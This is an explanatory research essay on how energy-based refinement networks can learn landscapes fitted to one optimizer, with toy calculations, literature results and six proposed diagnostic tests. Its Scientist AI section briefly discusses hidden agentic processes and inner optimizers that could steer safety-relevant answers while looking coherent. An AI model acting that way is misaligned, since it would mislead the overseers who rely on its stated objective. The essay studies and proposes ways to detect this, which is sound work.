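# Empirical tests for whether a refinement network has learned to steer its optimizer

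## How a network can steer the optimizer that runs on it

A refinement network is a neural network whose output is used to improve a draft answer over several steps. The first draft is poor, often all zeros or random noise. Most neural networks, by contrast, produce an answer in a single pass, such as a label for a photograph. Researchers have built refinement networks to clean up noisy images and to mark who did what to whom in a sentence, and more recently to solve mazes and chessboard puzzles.

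In one common design the network gives each draft a single number, the energy, and a lower energy means a better answer. Take one input and picture the energies of all its possible answers as heights on a map. That surface is the landscape. A fixed optimizer then moves the draft downhill. The optimizer is a short hand-written rule with a set step size and a set number of steps, and training never touches it. The usual rule is gradient descent:

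y(t+1) = y(t) − γ·dE/dy

Here y(t) is the draft after t steps (the iterate), E is the energy, dE/dy is the slope of the energy at the current draft, and γ (gamma) is the step size. The rule decreases y where the slope is positive, increases it where the slope is negative, and leaves it unchanged where the slope is zero. The optimizer stops after T steps and outputs the final draft, y(T).

Dai and Du (2026), in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*, treat this procedure as a way to predict the y that has the lowest energy. An ordinary one-pass network fits the same rule. If f(x) is its output for the input x, the energy ‖y − f(x)‖²/(2σ²), with σ any positive constant, has a single minimum at f(x), so no search is necessary. A more complicated energy requires a search, which may end at a local minimum that is not the lowest.

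If the output minimizes the energy, we can explain the system's answer by studying the energy landscape alone, without the path the optimizer took. But training can make this condition false by producing a landscape whose minima lie away from the right answers, yet which still leads one particular optimizer to the right answer from its usual starting point in its usual number of steps. This is landscape shaping, in which the network has in effect learned to steer its optimizer. "Steer" implies no intention here, and the effect can occur in a landscape with only two adjustable parameters.

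### Training through the steps, or one step at a time

Whether shaping can occur depends on how the network learns. In end-to-end training, the computer runs all T steps of the optimizer, compares the final iterate with the right answer, and passes the error back through those steps to the network's parameters. This is also called unrolled training, because the program lays out the T steps as one long chain of computation. Belanger, Yang and McCallum (2017), in *End-to-End Learning for Structured Prediction Energy Networks*, used it for energies that score a whole structured output, such as a fully labelled sentence, and credited the idea to a 2012 paper by Domke. Once T is fixed, the chain behaves like any other network that maps an input to a prediction, so standard training tools apply. Each step already contains a derivative, so differentiating through it requires second derivatives.

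Belanger and colleagues found the method substantially more accurate than the earlier way of training such energies, which becomes unreliable when the optimizer cannot find the true minimum. They also considered it an advantage that the energy is "precisely tuned" to one minimization procedure. However, when they trained for fast convergence, they found it important to use the same number of descent steps, T, in training and in use. They wrote that with a small T the "contract" that the system performs energy minimization no longer holds, because the descent has not converged, though this may be acceptable if the predictions are accurate. Some of their experiments did well with T = 3.

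A network can learn to steer its optimizer because end-to-end training accounts for how each step affects the final answer. In a ten-step run, changing the draft at step five changes every later draft, so training adjusts the slope at step five to improve the answer at step ten. A loss on the final draft alone doesn't require the fifth draft to be a good answer or the landscape to be flat where the optimizer stops.

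Local training gives each refinement step its own target, and no gradient passes from one step to another. Implementations usually block the gradient with a stop-gradient, an instruction to treat a value as a constant during training. With a stop-gradient between two steps, training doesn't adjust the earlier step for its effect on the later one. In *Controlling Neural Networks via Energy Dissipation* (2019), for example, a network learns to predict downhill directions from separate iterations, without unrolling the sequence.

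Dai and Du draw the same contrast between two methods of learning an energy. Iterative Reasoning through Energy Minimization (IREM) supervises where the descent ends, using the squared distance between the final iterate and the known solution as its loss. Equilibrium Matching instead supervises how a draft should move. It blends a clean data point with random noise and trains the network to output a known direction at the blended point; in one variant, that output is the slope of an energy. The target shrinks to zero at the clean data point, so training encourages descent to stop at the right answers. IREM's loss does not do this directly, and Dai and Du note that training on a finite number of steps does not guarantee better predictions from a longer run.

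### A landscape with two adjustable numbers

The difference shows up in the simplest landscape there is, a single bowl:

E(y) = ½a(y − m)²

The number m is the position of the bottom and a is the steepness of the sides. This energy is the one-dimensional case of the one-pass energy above, with a = 1/σ² and m in place of f(x). The stated rule gives the right answer, y*, only if m = y*.

The slope is a(y − m), so one step of gradient descent gives

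y(t+1) − m = (1 − γa)(y(t) − m)

Each step multiplies the distance to the bottom by the same factor, 1 − γa. If the draft starts at 0, its distance from the bottom is −m at first and −m(1 − γa)^T after T steps. The output is therefore

y(T) = m(1 − (1 − γa)^T)

End-to-end training compares only this output with y*. It fixes the product on the right-hand side, but m and a can vary as long as that product stays the same. With γ = 0.1, a = 1 and T = 10, (1 − γa)^T is 0.9^10, or 0.349, so the descent covers 65.1% of the distance to the minimum. For the output to equal y*, the minimum must be at m = y*/0.651 = 1.535y*. The training error is then zero, even though the minimum of the energy is off by 53.5%.

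A local rule constrains the slope itself, for example by training it at every draft to equal y − y*, the signed distance from the right answer. Only a = 1 and m = y* satisfy this rule. The bottom is now in the right place, but ten steps still cover only 65.1% of the distance, so the output is 0.65y*. A user who sees only the result after ten steps would reasonably prefer the end-to-end network.

The same energy can satisfy both rules. If a = 10, then γa = 1, the factor 1 − γa is zero, and the draft reaches the minimum in one step. With m = y*, this energy has zero end-to-end error for any number of steps. It also satisfies a local rule that requires each step to cover the whole remaining distance. End-to-end training therefore allows shaping but does not require it.

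| Final draft, in multiples of y* | End-to-end (a = 1, m = 1.535y*) | Local (a = 1, m = y*) | Both rules (a = 10, m = y*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 steps from 0 | 0.63 | 0.41 | 1.00 |
| 10 steps from 0, as in training | 1.00 | 0.65 | 1.00 |
| 20 steps from 0 | 1.35 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| 100 steps from 0 | 1.54 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| One step of Newton's method | 1.54 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 steps from y* | 1.35 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
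| 10 steps from 0, step size doubled | 1.37 | 0.89 | 0.00 |

Which solution training finds depends on where it starts. Suppose y* = 1 and end-to-end training starts from the unshaped energy, a = 1 and m = 1, with gradient descent adjusting both numbers at the same small learning rate. The output is too low at first, so training raises both numbers until they settle near a = 1.22 and m = 1.37. The bottom of the bowl is then no longer at the right answer. The solution at a = 10 was available throughout, but the shaped solution was closer to the starting point.

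After five steps, the draft reaches 0.63y* under the shaped energy and 0.41y* under the local energy. Both fall short because five steps are too few, so an early shortfall is not evidence of steering. With more steps, the draft gradually approaches y* under the local energy and stays there. Under the shaped energy, it passes y* at step ten and continues to 1.35y* at step twenty and finally to 1.535y*. Between steps ten and twenty, the shaped energy falls to about an eighth of its value at step ten, so the draft improves by the network's own score even as it moves steadily further from y*.

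The pattern to look for is therefore an answer that moves away from the correct one on a longer run, provided the step size is small enough for the descent to settle (in this example, γa below 2). The longer run must be much longer, because the shaped energy gives the closer answer at every budget up to fourteen steps, and the local energy overtakes it at fifteen.

Real networks can show the same pattern. *NOVAS* (2020) discusses a regression experiment in which unrolled gradient descent reached a very low error even though the learned energy did not reflect the true relationship between input and output.

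Many systems fall between the two kinds of training because passing gradients through every step takes a lot of compute. In practice, IREM passes them through only the final update. *Energy-Based Reasoners* (2026), a design for solving puzzles by energy descent, passes them through the last seven of 15 to 21 steps. Truncating backpropagation does not by itself prevent shaping. In the bowl with a held at 1, full backpropagation corrects m by the final error times 0.651, while backpropagation through the last step alone corrects it by the final error times 0.1. Both corrections vanish only when the tenth draft equals y*, so both runs end with m at 1.535y*, though the last-step run takes longer to get there. A stop-gradient blocks gradients between steps, but as long as the training target is still a correct last draft, the bottom of the bowl can end up in the wrong place.

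Varying the number of steps or the starting draft during training has a stronger effect. If the number of steps varies randomly between training examples, as in *Energy-Based Reasoners*, the output has to equal y* after fifteen steps and also after sixteen. In the bowl, this is possible only if the draft has already stopped moving, which puts m at y*. Random starting drafts also push m to y*, because the final draft contains the starting draft multiplied by (1 − γa)^T, and the error can be zero for every start only if that term vanishes. A landscape over thousands of dimensions is far more flexible than a bowl with two parameters, so this argument shows the direction of the training pressure but doesn't guarantee how a large network will behave.

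### Why a stated objective matters for Scientist AI

Some proposals for safe AI depend on being able to explain a system's answers by an objective that its designers wrote down. A prominent one is Scientist AI, a research programme of Yoshua Bengio and the nonprofit LawZero. It aims to build a system that estimates how probable a statement is and has no preference about what happens next. *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (Bengio, 2025) describes the underlying worry as capable systems with goals that people did not choose and that usually arise implicitly during training. Bengio's remedy is to fix the target in advance as the Bayesian posterior, the probability of a statement given the data and a broad prior.

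The argument depends largely on that target being unique. Bengio and his co-authors wrote in the programme's founding paper, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), that each query must have only one valid probability, because several equally correct answers could let hidden agentic processes manipulate outcomes. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues add in *The Scientist AI* that the training signal must be myopic, meaning that it reflects only the accuracy of the present prediction and carries no information about the prediction's later effects on the world.

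End-to-end training of a refinement network loosens both conditions on a small scale. A curve of pairs (a, m) gives zero error, so the objective does not determine which landscape the network learns. The training signal at an early step also depends on that step's effects, though only a few steps later and within the same computation. The parallel is limited, because a bowl with its bottom in the wrong place has no goals or model of the world, and LawZero is worried about downstream effects on people and institutions. The parallel supports only the narrower point that a low training error does not show that the stated rule describes how the system reaches its answers.

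The question also matters in practice because Scientist AI may refine its answers while it runs. The 2025 proposal allows the system to use extra computation at query time to generate explanations, arguments and proofs that improve a first, intuitive estimate. This refinement happens in words, without gradient descent on a draft, but whoever trains it still has to decide whether to use the error of the final estimate to train the intermediate steps.

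A later paper, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), does use a stop-gradient, but in a different place, where it keeps losses on predictions about the future from altering the beliefs that explain past data. Bengio and colleagues remain concerned about an inner optimizer, an optimization process that arises in the network's own weights, which would give generally coherent explanations while steering the answers that matter for safety. They suggest searching for dangerous predictors among networks with nearly the same training loss. Finding many would refute their claim that such predictors are rare. Tests for landscape shaping address the smaller and more concrete question of whether a given network's output depends on the particular optimizer that ran on it.

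### Six ways to look for steering

No standard test for landscape shaping exists, but researchers have run several kinds of experiment that come close to one, usually for other reasons. The bowl example gives a first idea of what each kind can detect.

An optimizer swap replaces the training-time optimizer, or just its step size, and leaves the network unchanged. Newton's method, which divides the slope by the curvature and so reaches the minimum of a quadratic in one step, lands on y* with the local energy and on 1.535y* with the shaped one. A swap can also make a sound energy fail. For example, at double the step size, the draft on the a = 10 landscape alternates between 0 and 2y* forever.

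A budget test keeps the optimizer and runs it for fewer or more steps than in training. Its informative half is the long run.

A restart test runs the optimizer from different drafts and checks whether they end in the same place. In the bowl, two drafts that start a distance y* apart end 0.35y* apart after ten steps on both the shaped and the local landscape, so the spread does not distinguish the two landscapes. Starting from the right answer does distinguish them, because the local energy leaves the draft where it is, while the shaped energy moves it to 1.35y*.

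A stationarity check tests whether the output is at a minimum of the energy, or at least at a point where the slope is zero. The check is needed because, as Amos and Yarats explained in *The Differentiable Cross-Entropy Method* (2019), an energy trained through gradient descent may overfit to the number of steps, so that the output is not even a local minimum. Belanger and colleagues had already suggested, as future work, adding a penalty on the size of the slope to the training loss. In the bowl, both energies with a = 1 fail the check at their own ten-step output, the local one because descent has not yet converged. Measuring the slope at the known right answer is more informative, since it is zero there for the local energy and −0.54y* for the shaped one.

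Probing the iterates means examining the intermediate drafts to see whether each improves on the last and whether they carry information that only the later steps can use. This is useful because the final draft can be good even when the steps leading to it are strange. *Robust Stochastically-Descending Unrolled Networks* (2023) contains an example from the reverse problem, in which the objective is fixed and the network learns the optimizer. Without added constraints, the learned optimizer reached the optimum at its last layer along a path that no standard descent method would take.

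A matched training comparison trains two networks with the same architecture, data and optimizer, one end-to-end and the other locally, and then runs the other five tests on both. The first two columns of numbers in the table show such a comparison. At half the training budget, the local energy misses the right answer by 59% and the shaped energy by 37%, an error that would look like a failure without the comparison.

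## One-dimensional regression, where the whole landscape can be seen

The clearest demonstration of landscape shaping comes from a toy problem, but the networks used in it are based on a practical design, the structured prediction energy network (SPEN). A SPEN is a refinement network that predicts many connected values at once, such as every pixel of a cleaned-up image. Older energy models usually broke the energy into small pieces so that a specialised search could minimize it. A SPEN requires only an energy and its slope, so the designer can use almost any differentiable network.

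### From a rule about the landscape to a rule about the output

The first SPENs, in 2016, learned from a margin loss borrowed from support vector machines:

loss = the largest value, over all y, of Δ(y, y\*) − E(y) + E(y\*), or zero if that value is negative

Δ(y, y\*) measures how wrong the candidate y is. The loss is zero only if every wrong answer's energy is higher than the right one's by at least Δ(y, y\*). A network that meets this condition has its lowest energy at y\*, so the stated rule holds.

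Training must find the candidate that violates the condition most, which is difficult because the landscape may have many valleys. If the search misses a violation, the loss is zero and the network learns nothing from that example. Belanger and colleagues therefore switched to unrolled gradient descent, which does not need the true minimum and places a condition on the output instead of the landscape.

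Their results on noisy depth images suggest that a network can be accurate without fully minimizing its energy. They scored the cleaned images by peak signal-to-noise ratio, where higher is better. Networks trained with three descent steps beat similar networks trained with twenty, which often smoothed the images too much. Their best result was 40.4, against 36.3 for an earlier method that unrolled a more sophisticated optimizer on a simpler energy. However, each network used the number of steps it had trained with, so we can't tell from the scores where a three-step network would have ended up on a longer run. The margin loss still scored 37.7 on a simpler, convex energy, which has no suboptimal local minima to trap the search, against 36.4 for the first unrolled version.

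### Ten steps toward a curve

An image has too many dimensions for its energy landscape to be plotted, so Amos and Yarats, in *The Differentiable Cross-Entropy Method*, chose a problem small enough to draw. The input x is a number between 0 and 2π, and the target is y\* = x·sin(x). This curve rises to 1.82 near x = 2.03 and falls to −4.81 near x = 4.91. The network takes x and a draft y and returns an energy. Each prediction starts at y = 0 and takes ten steps of gradient descent on the energy, with a step size of 0.1. Training minimizes the squared error of the tenth draft.

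Writing out the ten steps shows how little this loss demands of the landscape:

y(10) = −0.1 × (s(0) + s(1) + … + s(9))

Here s(t) is the slope of the energy at draft t. For the prediction to be right, the ten slopes must add up to −10y\*. The sum doesn't include the slope at the tenth draft, which would have to be zero if that draft were at a minimum of the energy.

A straight ramp, E(y) = −y\*·y, has zero training error but no minimum. At x = 4.91, each step down this ramp moves the draft by −0.481, so ten steps reach −4.81 and twenty reach −9.63. A real network might not learn a ramp, because it is a smooth function that has to fit every x at once, but the training loss is no lower for a valley than for a ramp.

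Because x and y are both single numbers, the entire landscape fits on one contour plot with the target curve drawn over it. A reader can check stationarity by following the vertical line at any x and seeing whether the energy has a low point where the line crosses the curve. Amos and Yarats plotted the energies on a normalized log scale, which changes how deep a valley looks but not where its bottom is. The landscape from gradient descent failed the check. It moved the draft from zero to the curve, as training required, but had no minimum there.

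### Searching with samples instead of slopes

For comparison, Amos and Yarats trained a second network on the same task with the same loss and a different optimizer. The cross-entropy method, which dates from 1997, doesn't use slopes. It keeps a bell curve over the possible answers, initially centred here on y = 0, and repeats four operations:

1. Draw 100 candidate answers from the bell curve.
2. Compute the energy of each candidate.
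3. Keep the ten candidates with the lowest energies.
4. Move the centre of the bell curve to the average of those ten, and set its width to their spread.

After ten rounds, the centre is the prediction. This takes 1,000 evaluations of the energy, where gradient descent takes ten evaluations of the slope.

The third operation is an obstacle to end-to-end training. A small change in the energies usually leaves the same ten candidates in place, so the derivative of the selection is zero, and when one candidate does replace another the result jumps. The differentiable version gives each candidate a weight between 0 and 1 instead:

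w = 1 / (1 + exp((E − c)/τ))

The cutoff c is set so that the 100 weights add up to ten. The temperature τ controls how sharp the cutoff is, and as τ approaches zero the method becomes the ordinary one. Amos and Yarats used τ = 1. The new centre and width are now weighted averages, and the training error can pass back through all ten rounds.

Both networks reached the same training loss, but only the one trained with the cross-entropy method had its minima along the target curve. Amos and Yarats attribute the difference to the method's cloud of candidates, which covers a wider area of the landscape and has to narrow onto a minimum.

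The ramp illustrates their explanation. Under gradient descent, training can adjust the ramp's steepness until the tenth draft lands on y\*. The ordinary cross-entropy method uses only the order of the energies, which is the same on a gentle ramp as on a steep one. In the first round, the centre of the bell curve moves downhill by about 1.75 times the curve's width, and the width shrinks to about 0.4 of what it was. Later moves shrink in proportion, so the centre stalls about three starting widths from where it began, however steep the ramp. Training therefore can't steer this search by changing the steepness, though a valley at y\* does bring it there.

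Amos and Yarats also ran a budget test, running networks trained with ten iterations for other numbers of iterations. The predictions from gradient descent quickly became unreasonable. The results appear only as plots, with three training runs for each method and no table of errors. The plots are still useful because they connect the misplaced minima to a failure that a user would notice.

Both networks were trained end-to-end, with gradients through all ten iterations, so end-to-end training alone can't explain the misplaced minima. The choice of optimizer also matters, because the network can adjust the slope at each step of gradient descent but has less control over a sampling-based search.

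The paper presents all this as an illustration of the plain case. It notes that several starting points, or a random number of steps, might force the output to a local minimum, as both do in the two-parameter bowl. It also warns that its own method can overfit to its settings in less obvious ways. The ramp gives an example for the ordinary version. If the right answer lies three starting widths downhill, the search stops almost exactly there, even though the ramp has no minimum. A wider starting cloud would reveal the fault at once, but a longer run would not, because the cloud has already collapsed.

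### Gradients through the last iteration only

Exarchos, Pereira and colleagues repeated the experiment in *NOVAS* using code that Amos had shared with them, so their gradient-descent result is more a rerun than an independent replication. They added another optimizer, adaptive stochastic search. It also draws samples from a bell curve, but it uses all of them, giving more weight to those with lower energy, and moves the curve's centre toward their weighted average. The weights vary smoothly, so the method needs no softened cutoff.

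Exarchos and colleagues trained every network with ten inner iterations, then changed the optimizer's settings. The network trained with gradient descent had overfitted to ten iterations. The networks trained with the two sampling methods had not, although the cross-entropy method needed more iterations than adaptive stochastic search to reach the same error. They thought the gradient descent network had learned to compensate for a faulty inner optimizer. To them, the result looked more like ordinary regression than energy-based prediction, because the energy had captured no useful structure.

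They also trained adaptive stochastic search in two ways, one passing gradients through all ten iterations and the other only through the tenth. They reasoned that the search starts from an arbitrary guess, so there is no point in tracing an error back to it. The first nine iterations produce a good draft, and the gradient through the tenth is enough to train the network to adjust the energy nearby. Both versions learned minima on the curve, and the truncated version ran about five times as fast as the differentiable cross-entropy method.

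This reasoning doesn't cover networks that produce their own first draft, such as the SPENs of Belanger and colleagues. The part that produces the draft can learn from the error only if the error is propagated back to the start, and Exarchos and colleagues accept that this generally requires unrolling.

Leaving nine iterations out of the gradient computation is equivalent to placing a stop-gradient before the tenth. The experiment therefore shows that a network trained with a stop-gradient can learn a landscape with its minima in the right place, but not that the stop-gradient is responsible, because the fully unrolled version of the same search did equally well. The failure occurred with gradient descent, which Exarchos and colleagues tested only in fully unrolled form. Testing whether a stop-gradient prevents that failure would have required running gradient descent with gradients through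 only its last step.

Such a run may not reliably cure the fault, because truncating the gradient in the two-parameter bowl left the minimum in the same wrong place. A stop-gradient can change which zero-error landscape the training finds first, but it doesn't eliminate any of them.

The practical case for truncation is stronger. Exarchos and colleagues applied their search to a simulated investment problem with an index of 100 stocks, 20 of which the system could trade. Fully unrolled training was impossible, either because it ran out of memory or because the network failed to learn. They instead trained with five search iterations per decision, then used fifty iterations and twice as many samples at test time. The strategy beat the index by almost 5% on average over a simulated year, so the tenfold increase in iterations did no obvious harm. But a known equation supplied much of the function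 that the search was minimizing, so the network had less influence over its shape.

### Other starting points and another loss

Sodhi, Dexheimer and colleagues (2021) later replicated the x·sin(x) experiment in an appendix to *LEO*, a paper on robots that estimate their position from sensor readings. They chose it because they could draw the result, and they varied the starting draft as well as the optimizer. They unrolled both gradient descent and the Gauss–Newton method, which uses an estimate of the curvature to choose its steps, and trained each one from y = 0 and, separately, from the right answer.

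Every network reached a low final error. With the start at y = 0, both unrolled methods produced landscapes with several minima, some of them off the curve. The fault is therefore not limited to plain gradient descent with a small fixed step.

Starting the draft at the right answer during training produced a different landscape, because the loss then required only that the draft end where it began. A completely flat landscape would meet that requirement and would also pass a restart test that begins at the right answer, so this test is informative only for a network that wasn't trained from there.

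LEO, the method Sodhi and colleagues proposed, passes no gradients through the optimizer. It lowers the energy at the right answer and raises it at samples drawn around where the optimizer finished. Once the samples gather at the right answer, the two adjustments largely cancel. LEO learned a single valley along the curve from both starting points.

That is the best result of any method on this problem, because the landscape stayed the same when the starting point changed. However, it is not a clean test of blocking gradients. LEO's loss depends directly on the energy at y\*, much as the margin loss of the first SPENs did, and that alone could explain the well-placed valley.

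| Optimizer during training | Gradients pass through | What the loss measures | Minima, starting from y = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | All steps | Error of the last draft | Misplaced, or several with some off the curve |
| Gauss–Newton | All steps | Error of the last draft | Several, some off the curve |
| Cross-entropy method, differentiable | All steps | Error of the last draft | On the curve |
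| Adaptive stochastic search | All steps | Error of the last draft | On the curve |
| Adaptive stochastic search | Last step only | Error of the last draft | On the curve |
| Gauss–Newton, with LEO | No steps | Energy at y\* against energy at samples | One valley, on the curve |

The two rows for adaptive stochastic search are the only pair that differs solely in where the gradients pass, and their outcomes agree. The table has no such pair for the optimizers that went wrong.

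Blocking the gradient can also do harm, as Amos and Yarats found when controlling a cart with a pole hinged to it. A decoder network turned two numbers into a sequence of 20 control forces. The cross-entropy method searched over the two numbers for the lowest-cost sequence, and training adjusted the decoder to lower the cost of the sequence it found. One variant used the ordinary cross-entropy method and let no gradient pass back into the search.

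At every temperature, including this variant, training found a reasonable decoder at some point. But with further updates, the runs at lower temperatures made the decoder harder to search, and their results fell behind those at τ = 1. When the decoder took more than two numbers, it stayed searchable only if gradients were passed through the search. Passing gradients through an optimizer thus encourages the network to produce landscapes on which that optimizer works well. This helped in the control problem because the loss was the same cost the search minimized. On x·sin(x), the loss was the error of the last draft, which gradient descent could reduce even if the landscape had no minimum at the answer.

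## Image generators that work only at their training chain length

Many energy-based image generators are trained in nearly the same way as LEO, with no gradient passing through the optimizer. LEO learned a well-placed valley on x·sin(x), but the image generators often learn a landscape suited only to one sampler run for a specific number of steps.

### Sampling from an energy

An image generator has no single right answer, because a network trained on photographs of flowers should produce a different plausible flower each time. Its designers therefore read the energy as a probability:

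p(x) = exp(−E(x)) / Z

Here x is an image, and Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. An image whose energy is lower by 1 is about 2.7 times as likely. The stated rule is now that images appear with probability p(x). A correct output need not be at an energy minimum, so a stationarity check on a single image proves little. The distribution of outputs should stay the same when the sampler runs for longer.

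The usual sampler for this rule is Langevin sampling, which is gradient descent with random noise added at every step:

x(t+1) = x(t) − (ε²/2)·dE/dx + ε·z(t)

At each step, the noise z(t) is drawn anew for every pixel from a standard normal distribution, and ε sets the size of both the downhill step and the noise. The noise keeps the draft from settling at the bottom of a valley. If ε is small and the run is long enough, the run visits images at the frequencies given by p, wherever it began. Statisticians call such a run a chain, and the number of steps it needs before its images no longer depend on the starting point is the mixing time. The mixing time can be very long for images, because the chain has to cross high-energy regions to get from one valley to another.

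Maximum-likelihood training adjusts the network's parameters θ to make the training images as probable as possible under p. The gradient of its loss is a difference of two averages:

(average of dE/dθ over real images) − (average of dE/dθ over samples from p)

Each update therefore lowers the energy of real images and raises the energy of sampled ones. The two effects cancel once the samples match the data. Dai and Du write the loss with an explicit stop-gradient on the samples, so no gradient passes through the chain and the training is not end-to-end.

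The formula requires samples from p, but running a chain to convergence at every update takes too much computation. Researchers instead run a short chain, often 10 to 100 steps, and treat its last drafts as if they came from p. They may start the chain from random noise, from training images (contrastive divergence), or from where the previous update's chains stopped (persistent chains).

### The bowl again, with every gradient blocked

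The two-parameter bowl shows what goes wrong with a short chain. The chain takes the same ten steps from 0, with γ = 0.1, but with Langevin noise added. The data come from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 0.925, chosen so that a comes out at 1.

Training stops changing the bowl when the tenth drafts have the same mean and variance as the data. The noise averages out, so when a = 1 the mean of the tenth drafts is still 0.651m, and their variance is 0.925. Training therefore settles at a = 1 and m = 1.535μ, where end-to-end training also put the minimum in the noiseless bowl with the same steepness. The ten-step samples match the data exactly, but a long chain drifts to a mean of 1.535μ.

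No gradient passed through the chain, but each update drew new samples from the changed bowl and compared them with the data, which was enough to fit the bowl to a ten-step chain. A stop-gradient therefore can't rule out landscape shaping if the training signal still depends on where the chain ends.

This result is worse than the earlier one in one respect, because end-to-end training left a whole curve of solutions that included a sound one. Here the spread of the data fixes the steepness a, so when γa is below 1, training can stop only at a bowl whose minimum is in the wrong place. A longer chain reduces the error, to less than 1% with fifty steps. Starting the chains from data points also puts the minimum m at μ, because a chain that starts with the right mean keeps it only if the minimum is there too.

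### Realistic at 100 steps, oversaturated later

Nijkamp, Hill and colleagues (2020), in *On the Anatomy of MCMC-Based Maximum Likelihood Learning of Energy-Based Models*, found the same fault in real image models. They trained convolutional networks with 100 steps from uniform noise on handwritten digits (MNIST), flowers (Oxford Flowers 102), celebrity faces (CelebA) and small photographs of objects (CIFAR-10). After training, 100 steps from fresh noise gave realistic and varied images.

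Much longer chains did not work. On the flowers, the test started from real photographs and used a version of Langevin sampling that accepts or rejects each step to correct for the finite step size. The photographs turned into garish, oversaturated images with much lower energy than any real flower. The correction rules out crude steps as the cause of the drift, so the network assigned most of its probability to images unlike its training data.

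According to Nijkamp and colleagues, every earlier model of this kind had the same defect, though its developers hadn't noticed. Their examples include Du and Mordatch's 2019 ImageNet model. Earlier work had presented short-run images as approximate samples from p, and since those images looked good, nobody had a reason to run the chain longer.

They also worked out how the network fits itself to the chain. With noise starts and little Langevin noise, it adjusts its slopes so that

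(distance moved per step) × (number of steps) ≈ (distance from a noise image to a real image)

The path from noise to picture is then nearly a straight line. Adding steps during training doesn't help the chain mix, because the slopes shrink in proportion.

In a companion paper, *Learning Non-Convergent Non-Persistent Short-Run MCMC Toward Energy-Based Model*, Nijkamp, Zhu and colleagues (2019) report numbers that fit this account. They trained separate CIFAR-10 networks with different chain lengths and measured the average size of the slope along the chain. They scored the images by Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is lower for better images.

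| Steps in training | 5 | 10 | 25 | 50 | 75 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average slope | 7.78 | 3.85 | 1.76 | 0.97 | 0.65 | 0.49 |
| Steps × slope | 39 | 39 | 44 | 49 | 49 | 49 |
| FID | 213 | 183 | 92 | 68 | 65 | 64 |

A network trained with five-step chains has slopes sixteen times as steep as one trained with hundred-step chains. The product of steps and slope therefore rises by only about a quarter as the chain length rises twentyfold. This measurement of landscape shaping is about as direct as any in the literature, and the networks received no gradient through their sampler.

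The training loss doesn't show whether the chain has converged, because the difference between the average energy of real images and that of samples soon hovers around zero either way. In a two-dimensional toy problem, where Nijkamp and colleagues could plot both the samples and the learned density, 100-step samples reproduced the true distribution while the learned density was concentrated in a few sharp peaks.

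### What made long chains work

Nijkamp and his co-authors did train networks whose long chains stay realistic, which they believed were the first to do so. The most important change was setting the noise level, ε, to roughly the spread of the data in its narrowest direction, or about 0.015 for 32 × 32 images with pixel values between −1 and 1. Noise of that size keeps pushing drafts away from realistic images, so the network has to learn slopes that balance it. With weaker noise, the network can instead fit its slopes to the distance drafts must travel from the starting point.

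They also needed longer chains, about 20,000 steps per update when the chains started from noise. Persistent chains cut this to 500, because each chain carried on from where it had stopped. They kept a store of 10,000 images and advanced 100 of them at each update, so each image accumulated thousands of steps during training. They also replaced Adam, the usual training algorithm for such networks, with plain stochastic gradient descent at a low learning rate. Adam seemed to interfere with learning a realistic long-run distribution, and a high learning rate brought the fault back even when the noise was right.

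Starting chains from good images does not fix the problem by itself. When the noise was weak, chains that started at training images or continued from earlier samples pushed the network toward a completely flat energy. Sodhi and colleagues' experiment had the same loophole when the draft started at the right answer.

A converged energy landscape can be studied without the sampler used to train it. Nijkamp and colleagues took a converged energy trained on the flower images and grouped its minima into basins by how easily a chain could move between them. The basins corresponded to recognizable kinds of image. The same method could not have produced such a map from the earlier energies, whose low-energy points were the oversaturated images.

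### Keeping the chain and discarding the energy

The companion paper, by contrast, accepts the same misfit. It describes the short chain as "a wrong sampler of a wrong model" but argues that the chain is still a good generator. After training, Nijkamp and colleagues discard the probability p and keep only the procedure of 100 steps from uniform noise. They treat it as a 100-layer network with shared weights that turns a noise image into a picture.

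The justification for these generators is moment matching, which means fitting a model by making its averages agree with those of the data. When training settles, the average of dE/dθ over short-run samples equals its average over real images. If the network is a fixed set of image features with adjustable weights, dE/dθ is those features, so the short chain's samples match the real images in the average of every feature. In a fully trainable network, the statistics change as it learns, so the guarantee is harder to interpret, but the two averages still agree.

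The results at the training length were competitive for 2019. On CelebA, the short chain had an FID of 23.0, compared with 32.7 for DCGAN, a well-known adversarial generator. On a set of bedroom photographs, its FID was 44.2, compared with 54.2 for DCGAN.

Unlike a converged chain's output, each picture still depends on its starting noise, because 100 steps are too few to forget it. As a result, blending two starting images gave a smooth series of faces between two faces, and a search over starting images could find one that led to a given photograph. This dependence is useful in a generator, although a restart test would count it as a failure.

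This defence is sound for someone who only wants pictures. It changes the description of the generator's output from "samples from p" to "the output of these 100 steps", and the new description is true. By 2026 the defence had become a textbook position. Dai and Du write that an energy learned with short chains from noise need not be an accurate density, but that the energy and its sampler together still form a valid generator.

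The misfit does matter when someone uses the energy for anything else. Adding two energies multiplies their probabilities, so separately trained models can be combined without retraining. Dai and Du point out that this interpretation requires each energy to be a true log-probability, up to a constant. Using an energy to judge how unusual an image is has the same requirement. The companion paper doesn't dispute this, and ends by stating that the ultimate aim is still to learn valid energy models.

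### Boltzmann machines that remember their step count

The same effect appears in a restricted Boltzmann machine, a much simpler model that is easier to analyze than a convolutional network. It has one layer of binary units for the pixels and one layer of hidden binary units, with connections only between the layers. Its sampler redraws all the hidden units given the pixels, then all the pixels given the hidden units, and repeats. Because the units jump between 0 and 1, ordinary derivatives can't be passed through the chain.

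In *Equilibrium and non-Equilibrium regimes in the learning of Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, Decelle, Furtlehner and Seoane (2021) trained restricted Boltzmann machines with chains of k steps from random starts, for six values of k between 10 and 10,000. They saved copies of each machine at many points during training, sampled from each copy for up to 100,000 steps, and tracked image quality as the chains ran. Their measures included errors in the correlations between pixels and a test of whether generated images mix with real ones or cluster separately.

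After long training, output quality peaked when the number of test steps equalled k, the chain length used in training. A machine trained with ten steps drew good digits in the right proportions after ten steps, but much longer runs produced far too many 1s. The match between test steps and k held across the values of k and on the other datasets tested, nine in all, including faces and human genome data.

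A machine's own score is misleading here, as it was in the shaped bowl. The log-likelihood that a machine assigned to its samples reached the value for real digits at about step k and then kept rising, while the samples got worse by every outside measure.

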